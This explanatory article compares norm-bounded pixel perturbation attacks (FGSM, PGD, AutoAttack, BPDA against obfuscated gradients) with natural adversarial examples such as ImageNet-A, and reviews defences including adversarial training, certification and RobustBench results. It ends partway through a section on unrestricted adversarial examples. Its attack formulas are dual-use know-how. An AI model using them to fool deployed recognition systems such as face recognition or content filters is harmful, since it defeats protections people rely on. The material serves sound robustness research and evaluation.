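# Natural adversarial examples and norm-bounded perturbation attacks as threat models for image recognition

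## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "panda" or "candle". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled photographs. They are accurate on ordinary photographs, but they also make errors that hardly any person would make. Researchers have produced such errors by altering images that a network classifies correctly, and have found others by searching unaltered photographs for ones it misclassifies.

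In a well-known perturbation attack, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added a tiny computed change to each pixel of a panda photograph. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) notes that the change is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, the finest step that an 8-bit file can record, so an ordinary image file would not preserve it.

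The second case is an unedited photograph of a candle. ResNet-50, a standard baseline network, classified it as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) found the photograph for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading images in bulk and discarding those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They published 7,500 of the remaining images as a test set called ImageNet-A.

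Both networks are old, and the candle example is a poor guide to what current systems can do. *DINOv2* (2023) lists an accuracy of 63.8% on ImageNet-A for OpenCLIP, a large model trained on pairs of images and captions. ResNet-50 scores close to zero because the dataset was built from images it misclassifies. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that small pixel changes still lower the accuracy of newer models such as LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models that answer questions about pictures.

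### What a classifier computes

An image enters the network as a long list of numbers, which record how bright each pixel is in each colour. The network turns this list into one score per class. A last step, called softmax, converts the scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These numbers work as probabilities. In an example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), the output for one picture might be 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the network's confidence. The label can be wrong even when confidence is high, as the candle example shows.

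The loss measures how bad an output is, given the correct label. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The unaltered panda image, at 57.7%, has a loss of about 0.55. After the change, the network assigns 99.3% to "gibbon", so "panda" gets at most 0.7% and the loss is at least 4.96. For the candle, the loss is at least 7.4.

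The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. During training, these numbers are the network's weights, and the training program repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, calculate the slopes with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered the panda image in this way.

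Test error is the share of images that a network misclassifies in a set it did not train on. It predicts performance in use only if the images in use are drawn independently and from the same source as the test images. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker can violate both conditions by choosing unusual inputs and repeatedly sending one that works. Random testing also misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

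### ImageNet

Much of the evidence on both kinds of failure comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first released in 2009. Its builders took its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, gathered pictures from the web, and paid crowd workers to check the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

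When researchers say a model was "trained on ImageNet", they usually mean a subset of the collection called ImageNet-1k, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes. This subset was used in the 2012 edition of a yearly competition and has 1,000 classes, with one correct label per photograph. It contains over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most published "test" results are results on the validation set.

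ImageNet's labels have faults. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes. The validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks. Many of the "tiger cat" images show tigers, because the crowd workers judged only whether a proposed label fitted and saw no alternatives.

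Label errors matter more when collecting natural adversarial examples than in norm-bounded perturbation attacks. A perturbation attack usually starts from an image that the network already classifies correctly and tests whether changing the pixels changes the answer. A search for photographs that a network misclassifies will also collect photographs with wrong labels, such as a mislabeled photograph of a tiger that the network correctly identifies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore restricted ImageNet-A to 200 classes that are hard to confuse, and checked the photographs by hand.

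### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the current generation of neural networks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of such attacks, traces the idea to theoretical work of 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The term "adversarial example" dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. (A group led by Battista Biggio published a similar attack independently in the same year.)

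Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to be stable, since a very small change to a picture cannot turn one object into another. They tested this by searching for the smallest change that would make a network give a label they chose. They found such a change for every image and network they tried. Their best-known figure shows altered pictures that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, all labels "ostrich". Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, while computed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

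After the 2013 finding, many researchers used "adversarial example" to mean a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace this usage partly to that finding. Goodfellow describes a practical reason for it as well. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires knowing the correct label, and human labelling is slow and costly. If the new image differs very little from a labelled one, the old label still holds and the whole test can run without people.

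The narrow meaning is still common. The NIST taxonomy describes adversarial examples as similar to the original sample, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines one as a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real input.

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper, came to prefer a broader definition. The OpenAI post, which Goodfellow wrote with five colleagues, defines them as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no requirement that the perturbation be small. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gave the example of an apple in a mesh bag, photographed with a phone. A leading vision model offered only the tag "material", while Goodfellow's family could tell it was fruit and guessed an apple. In Goodfellow's view, the picture counts as an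 adversarial example because the photographer looked for a setting that would fool the model.

The same lecture adds that an adversarial example only has to be an attempt to fool a model, whether or not it succeeds. If the definition required success, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and would measure nothing. ImageNet-A has this problem with the ResNet-50 used to filter it. The dataset includes only photographs that this model misclassified, so ImageNet-A scores are informative only for other models.

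In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues adopted the broad definition and proposed the name "natural adversarial example" for a real, unmodified photograph selected because a fixed model gets it wrong. They argued partly from Gilmer and colleagues' point that attackers can often submit any input they like, so an attacker who knows what kind of picture a classifier gets wrong can send more pictures of that kind without computing anything.

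It is debatable whether the photographs in ImageNet-A are "designed" to cause a mistake. The people who uploaded them to nature and photo-sharing sites were not trying to fool anyone, and the only adversarial step was selecting them for the dataset. Gilmer and colleagues would probably still accept them as adversarial examples, since they define an adversarial example as any input supplied by an adversary, whatever its other properties. That seems the better definition, though it means that the same photograph is an adversarial example when an attacker submits it and an ordinary hard case when a customer does.

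*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the phrase "natural adversarial examples" differently, for natural-looking synthetic images produced by a generative network. The 2019 sense refers to real photographs. ImageNet-A is still used as a test set, for instance in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

### Threat models

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and people judge a system against it. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of any defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for example, corrupt the network's weights. The researchers also expect critics to attack a defence within its stated threat model. If its designers claim that it withstands pixel changes up to a certain size, a strange photograph that fools it does not refute the claim, even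 though the photograph may matter to people who rely on the system.

An attacker may want any error or one particular error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both cases. Let C(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and y the correct label. An untargeted attack succeeds with an input x′ if C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally needs only an untargeted attack, since any failure of the copyright filter will do. Someone who wants to get past face recognition into a secure building needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake them for a person who has access. The 2013 attack that made a classifier label images as ostriches was targeted. ImageNet-A is untargeted, and searching for photographs is generally a poor way to carry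 out a targeted attack, since the searcher is limited to the errors that existing photographs cause.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights. An attacker with black-box access does not know the model's internals but can usually submit inputs and see the outputs. Goodfellow complains that researchers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access and should state which they mean. Some attackers see the full list of probabilities and others only the final label; some know the network's design but not its weights, which NIST calls a gray-box attack. Researchers mostly test defences with white-box attacks, reasoning that a system that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one. The change to the panda required white-box access because the gradient depends on the weights, while the filtering behind ImageNet-A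 required only ResNet-50's outputs.

The two threat models differ most in what the attacker may do. Gilmer and colleagues ask first where the input comes from. In the standard pixel attack the attacker receives an image and may not swap it for another. The attacker may only add a norm-bounded perturbation, a change whose size, by some chosen measure of distance, stays within a fixed limit:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

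The limit ε is the perturbation budget. If it is measured as the largest change to any single pixel value, a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attacker who uses natural adversarial examples has no starting image and no budget, and can use any real photograph that clearly shows the required object, such as a cat. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues call a content-constrained input.

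The two threat models also differ in who moves first. A pixel attack is computed anew for each model, so the defender has to commit to a network before the attacker responds. ImageNet-A is a fixed set of pictures chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so for every later model the attacker has already moved. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this order favours the defender, who can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A good score on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of security than it may look, since a new search aimed at the later model could find new failures.

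### Questions that separate the two

- Who can produce the failure? One route calls for gradients or a way to do without them, along with control over the exact pixels that reach the network. The other calls for a large supply of photographs and some means of learning which ones fail.
- Who would notice? The altered panda looks like the original, but the candle photograph also looks like nothing more than a candle.
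- Does the failure carry over to other models? Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the conference version of the 2019 paper, report reliable transfer for unmodified photographs and conclude that vision models have weaknesses in common.
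- Do defences against one help with the other? Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks. They think it almost certain, though, that a model without the first will lack the second, and on that ground they defend work on the narrower problem.
- Which of the two resembles what goes wrong in use? Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded attack a toy game, valuable for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and irrelevant to most practical security. Photographs that somebody selected because one network failed on them are not a fair sample of what a deployed system sees either.

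## How a norm-bounded perturbation attack works

In the standard pixel attack, the starting image x is what Gilmer and colleagues call "a draw from the data distribution", and the attacker can only add a perturbation δ, a list with one number for each pixel value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, write the condition for a successful attack in roughly this form:

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

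Here f(x + δ)_c is the network's score for class c, and argmax picks the class with the highest score. The attacker has white-box access. Researchers set ε low enough that no perturbation within the limit should change the true label, although how closely such a limit follows human vision is a separate question.

### Measuring the size of a change

A norm reduces a list of numbers to a single size. Most work on these attacks uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

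‖δ‖_∞ = max_i |δ_i|

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares:

‖δ‖_2 = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

An L-infinity budget of ε lets an attacker change every pixel value at once, each by at most ε. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual L2 budget for these images is 0.5, which allows a change of half the brightness range to one value or about 2.3/255 to each of the 3,072 values. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, and a perturbation that changes every value by that amount has an L2 norm of about 1.74. On ImageNet the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255.

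A robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks, the two main families of vision model. One found transformers more robust, and the other found no difference. The paper attributes the conflict to different budgets, and it plots accuracy over a range of budgets instead of reporting it at one.

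### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered the panda image with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one calculation. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value, keeps only the sign of each slope, and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y))

The method changes each pixel by the full amount allowed, regardless of how steep the slope is. An L-infinity bound limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

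A linear score shows why such small changes add up. Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, so 150,528 values, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i

Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. The attacker raises each value that has a negative weight and lowers each value that has a positive one. Every value then pulls the score down by 0.001 × 0.0314, and the total is

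150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Now suppose that each value moves by the same amount but a coin toss decides the direction. The contributions mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The computed change is 388 times as large as this typical random one, and 388 is the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image. When all n contributions have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to n, while the typical size of a sum with random signs grows only with √n, so the ratio between them is n/√n = √n. For an image with three million values, the ratio would be about 1,700.

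When the first of two classes scores 4.6 higher than the second, softmax gives the first 99% confidence. Random noise leaves that confidence at 99%, but the attacker's change lowers it to about 47%, so the model predicts the second class instead.

The example simplifies a real network in two ways. Real weights differ in size, which makes the ratio smaller than its maximum of √n. A real network is also nonlinear, so the slopes change as the image changes. FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation of a linear score, but on a network it uses slopes measured at the original image, which may be wrong by the time the full perturbation has been applied.

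### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by recalculating the slopes along the way. The attacker takes a small step of size α, measures again from the new position, and repeats:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x_t), y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves an image that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel value. If a value started at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108. The attacker also clips values to stay between 0 and 255. Under an L2 budget, the attacker scales down any perturbation longer than ε until its length is ε. The attacker also usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign.

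The number in a name like PGD-20 is the number of steps. PGD-20 with steps of 1/255 is a common test on ImageNet. Its steps add up to 20/255, five times a budget of 4/255, which leaves room for the search to change direction. Many attackers run the search several times from random points inside the allowed set, because different starting points can lead to different results. For a targeted attack, they compute the loss for the label they want and take steps that reduce it.

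PGD is a local search. It can stop at a perturbation that the network withstands while a successful one exists elsewhere within the budget.

### Robust accuracy and weak attacks

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Nobody can test every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly.

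That count is an upper bound, since any image that falls to the attack is certainly not robust, but some images may survive only because the attack was weak. Too few steps, a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss all raise the reported figure. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four defended ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The last column gives their accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks.

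| Network | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even with a hundred steps, PGD overstates the robustness of ResNet-101 by more than four points. That error occurs with sound defences, and it can be far larger when a defence interferes with the attack. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. A very small change then leaves the output unchanged, so every slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust, although a change big enough to cross a rounding threshold may still fool it. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. An attacker can get round it by calculating the slopes as if the rounding were absent, a technique called BPDA, or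 by using an attack that doesn't use slopes.

Many published defences turned out to work in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The paper recommended testing each defence with a new attack designed for it, and later designers tried to do so. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined thirteen defences, most of whose designers had attempted such tests, and circumvented them all.

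### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 so that a reliable test would no longer depend on how skilfully, or how willingly, designers attacked their own work. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- PGD with step sizes that adjust automatically, using the ordinary classification loss.
- The same search with a loss based on the gaps between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a large number can flatten the slopes of the ordinary loss, but it does not affect this one.
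- A targeted attack (FAB) that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune. Croce and colleagues report that, for almost every model they tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the accuracy under attack given in the original paper.

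RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting designers' figures. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without adding much robustness. They also warn when an AutoAttack result looks unreliable and list any lower accuracy that another attack achieves.

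RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists 98 defended networks at a budget of 8/255. Four of them, all from papers that proposed ways to improve robustness, keep less than 2% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. This share understates how often defences fail in general, because the maintainers exclude the kinds most likely to fail.

Accuracy under AutoAttack is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One defence in the table, k-winners-take-all, has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% after many more restarts of Square Attack. Another, which adds a differential equation solver to an existing network, drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker also tries perturbations computed on the original network.

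### Proof instead of attack

A certified defence gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a given image, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. A valid proof also covers future attacks within that budget. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which such a proof succeeds, and notes that it can never exceed accuracy under AutoAttack.

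For the linear score above, no perturbation within 8/255 can move the score by more than 4.7, so any image that scores above 4.7 is provably safe. Robustness is harder to prove for deep networks. One common method starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, the range that each later number can take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof is complete. The ranges widen at each layer because the method allows for combinations that no real perturbation could produce, so many robust images fail the test. Croce and colleagues report that certified robustness often falls well short of true robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

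One verified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has tight bounds on its accuracy under attack, but it is much less accurate than the best unverified network. Its provable accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between them, a range of 0.4 points. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The best unverified network in the table scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack.

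Randomized smoothing is another approach, and it scales to larger networks. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, the method guarantees, at a stated confidence level, that no change to the image below a certain L2 size would change the result.

A certificate covers one image, one norm and one budget. It guarantees only that the predicted label is stable, and checking whether that label is right requires knowing the correct one. A verifier could in principle certify that a network calls the candle photograph a jack-o'-lantern under every perturbation within the budget.

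### Adversarial training

The leading networks on RobustBench without a certificate owe most of their robustness to adversarial training, which turns the attack into part of the training procedure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, state the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

min_θ Σ_(x,y) max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

The inner part, the maximum, finds the perturbation that hurts the network most on each training image. The outer part, the minimum, looks for the weights θ that make the resulting losses as small as possible. In practice the training program alternates between them:

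1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each image.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Go on to the next batch, and compute new perturbations against the updated network.

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with three PGD steps takes about four times the computation of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times. Their system, AdvXL, saves computation by training first on small images with one PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three. On ImageNet, the short second stage raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 39.3% to 52.5%.

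Since PGD only approximates the inner maximum, adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, but it has remained effective where many more sophisticated defenses failed. Madry and colleagues' 2018 CIFAR-10 network still has 44.04% accuracy at 8/255 after years of attacks by researchers. The top entry in the table, at 73.71%, uses the same basic method with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

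Training against perturbations bounded in one norm can also protect against perturbations bounded in another. AdvXL trained its largest network only on L-infinity perturbations, yet the network keeps 70.4% accuracy on ImageNet under an L2 budget of 2. This result does not show whether the benefit extends to hard real photographs.

Making a network robust in this way lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 defended ImageNet networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same design. The defended networks were on average 8.52 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, and only one was more accurate than its counterpart, by 0.39 points. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from model libraries and published papers, so part of the gap may come from other differences in training. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes,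 the gap was 13.96 points where the designs matched exactly.

### Current results on ImageNet

As of July 2026, the top ImageNet entry on RobustBench had 62.12% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and 78.80% accuracy on unaltered images, according to Bunzel. The newest network on the leaderboard was from 2024.

The 62.12% is probably too high. The entry combines an adversarially trained Swin-L network with MeanSparse, an operation that designers add after training to suppress small variations inside the network. MeanSparse appears to help on CIFAR-10 as well, where it lifts one network from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack. A BPDA attack aimed at the operation brings that down to 73.10%, below the network without it. The same thing happened to a second CIFAR-10 network and, on the CIFAR-100 table of RobustBench, to a third, which fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Swin-L without MeanSparse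 scores 59.6% on ImageNet in AdvXL's comparison, and that is the safer figure for this network. (Reznik and colleagues' 62.3% for Swin-L comes from only 1,000 images, where chance alone can shift the result by a point or two.)

AdvXL's own result is higher than any on the leaderboard. Its largest network has a billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of more than a billion captioned web images. It reaches 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 validation images, and 83.9% without an attack.

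Scale without adversarial training does not have this effect. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. It classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but none of the attacked ones at 4/255. ΔCLIP, a version that the researchers trained adversarially from the start, scored 74.8% on unaltered images and 60.0% on attacked ones. Even with AdvXL's best network, AutoAttack can use the same budget to change the answer on about 15% of the images that the network would otherwise get right.

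## How natural adversarial examples are found

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by keeping only the photographs that a chosen classifier got wrong, a method they call adversarial filtration. Running the classifier took little effort, but it was hard to make sure that each error came from the network and not from a wrong label or an unclear picture.

### Building ImageNet-A

The team first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping those for which an error would be egregious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Many confusions among the full 1,000 classes are forgivable, and an error such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier reveals little about a classifier. The team left out rare classes, such as "snow leopard", classes that had changed since 2012, such as "iPod", and coarse ones, such as "spiral". They also dropped classes that often form the background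 of a picture, such as "valley", and classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house".

The researchers then downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, where users upload and identify pictures of wildlife, from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and through the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels and tags gave each picture a probable class before any researcher looked at it. ImageNet's test set was too small a source, because some classes would have had no images left after the first round of filtering.

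The team filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. They trained one further on the 200 chosen classes and used only the other's scores for those classes. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The team removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

This last rule limits the network's confidence in the correct class, so a photograph can stay in the dataset even if the network was unsure of its wrong answer. Later descriptions sometimes get this wrong. For example, *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the rule as deleting images that the network misclassified with low confidence.

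Some errors, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, came up far more often than others, so the team made a shortlist in which no single confusion appeared more than 15 times. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list picked out clear, good-quality photographs that showed only one class. The manual work took several months. The team estimates that people label about 90% of the selected photographs correctly.

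Nobody edited the photographs in ImageNet-A, but the collection as a whole is unusual. The team measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of features that a network extracts from them. The FID is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. Language researchers had already used adversarial filtration, but only to remove the easiest examples. ImageNet-A also leaves out examples of medium difficulty and keeps only the hardest.

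### The dragonfly class

The team published the counts for one class, dragonflies:

| Stage | Images left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% |
| After the cap on repeated confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% |
| After selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

Only about one download in 1,000 ended up in the dataset, but that figure makes usable failures look rarer than they are. The team stopped at 80 for lack of time and reports that it could have chosen hundreds more from the shortlist. If "hundreds" means at least 200, the shortlist held at least 280 suitable photographs, or one for every 290 downloads. The cap had also discarded 7,473 photographs only because they repeated a confusion. At most, one download in nine was a usable failure, and that would require every photograph that passed the filter to be a sound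 picture of a dragonfly.

The errors were also varied, since a shortlist of 1,452 images with at most 15 per confusion must include at least 97 different wrong answers. These figures all come from one class, one website and one old network, and a better classifier would leave fewer images to choose from.

The ResNet-50s only found candidates. A person then had to confirm that each photograph showed the intended class, such as a dragonfly, and nothing else on the class list. The researchers report viewing tens of thousands of candidates across the classes.

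If a few of the original labels were wrong, filtering would have increased their share. For example, if 1% of the dragonfly labels on iNaturalist were wrong, about 814 photographs would show something else. The networks would rarely classify these as dragonflies, so nearly all would pass the filter and make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs that remained.

### The same objective over a different set

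A pixel attack on an image x₀ with correct label y looks for

max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(f(x₀ + δ), y)

If P_y is a finite pool of real photographs that show class y, adversarial filtration can take almost the same form:

max_(x ∈ P_y) L(f(x), y)

Both searches use the network f, the loss L and the label y in the same way, but cover different sets of images.

| | Pixel attack | Adversarial filtration |
|---|---|---|
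| What the searcher varies | The perturbation δ | The choice of photograph x |
| Allowed images | Everything within ε of x₀ | The photographs in the pool |
| Number of allowed images | More than 143,000 digits long, at 4/255 on a 224 × 224 image | 81,413 for dragonflies |
| How the search proceeds | Follows the slopes of the loss | Scores every photograph |
| Source of the correct label | The original image | User labels, then human review |

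The pixel attack covers vastly more images than the pool, but at a small budget they all look like x₀, whereas the pool's photographs show different insects, backgrounds, distances and light. Scoring every photograph in the pool is certain to find the worst one, while PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Neither result extends beyond its own set, so a network that classifies all 81,413 dragonflies correctly may still fail on a new photograph.

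ImageNet-A departs from the formula by keeping a varied sample of photographs with a loss above a threshold, rather than looking for the single photograph with the highest loss. The 15% limit on confidence corresponds to a loss of at least 1.90.

### Borderline cases

Several kinds of image test the requirement, set by Hendrycks and colleagues, that a natural adversarial example be real and unmodified.

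*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) would count a photograph that nobody took or submitted with bad intentions, since it includes every natural image that a classifier gets wrong and describes such images as "more commonly known as test-time errors". That definition makes the term mean the same as "error", so it is better to keep the requirement that someone selected the photograph. Harmful intent is a poor requirement for both natural and norm-bounded adversarial examples, since most of the people who run PGD are researchers testing their own networks.

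A photograph that fools only one model is also a natural adversarial example, but only for that model. Later networks classify many ImageNet-A photographs correctly, so for those networks these photographs are ordinary test images. Researchers have to measure whether an error carries over to other models. In language research, errors often do not carry over. Hendrycks and colleagues note that examples filtered against BERT did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker language model.

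It is less clear whether staged photographs count as natural adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume "hot dog". People can see that it is a dog, and nobody has edited the picture. If "unmodified" refers to the image, the picture qualifies once somebody selects it for the error, whether the owner bought the costume for a party or to fool a classifier. But an attacker who can arrange a scene has more options than one who can only select from existing photographs.

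Crowd workers took the photographs in ObjectNet, another test set, following instructions about background, rotation and viewpoint. These photographs are staged but not adversarial, because they were not selected using a filter model's errors.

An unedited photograph can contain a computed attack. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames with a pattern that makes face recognition fail on ordinary photographs of the wearer. The pattern comes from optimisation against a model, so this method is closer to a pixel attack carried out on a physical object than to a search through photographs.

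### Attack and ordinary error in the NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines adversarial examples more narrowly. Its glossary describes one as "a modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It describes the wider category, an integrity violation, as deliberate interference that forces a system to perform badly. The taxonomy does not cover inaccuracy that arises outside adversarial use.

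This gives two tests, intent and modification. The intent test separates attacks from errors well enough, but the modification test excludes an unedited photograph even when an attacker submits it.

That requirement also fits badly with some of the taxonomy's own examples. Vassilev and colleagues list people who wore masks or wigs to get past the identity checks of ID.me, a face recognition service, among real-world evasion attacks. A person in a wig supplies a new sample rather than altering an existing one. In another of their cases, attackers used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation against a commercial detector of phishing pages. Gilmer and colleagues' broader definition covers all of these.

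### Unrestricted adversarial examples

In 2018 two groups proposed dropping the perturbation budget. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) designed a contest in which classifiers decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Defenders would submit a classifier that either answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would receive its code and weights and could send any picture. They would win if all the human judges agreed that the picture showed one of the two objects and the classifier confidently chose the other. A defender would win the main prize if no attack succeeded for 90 days.

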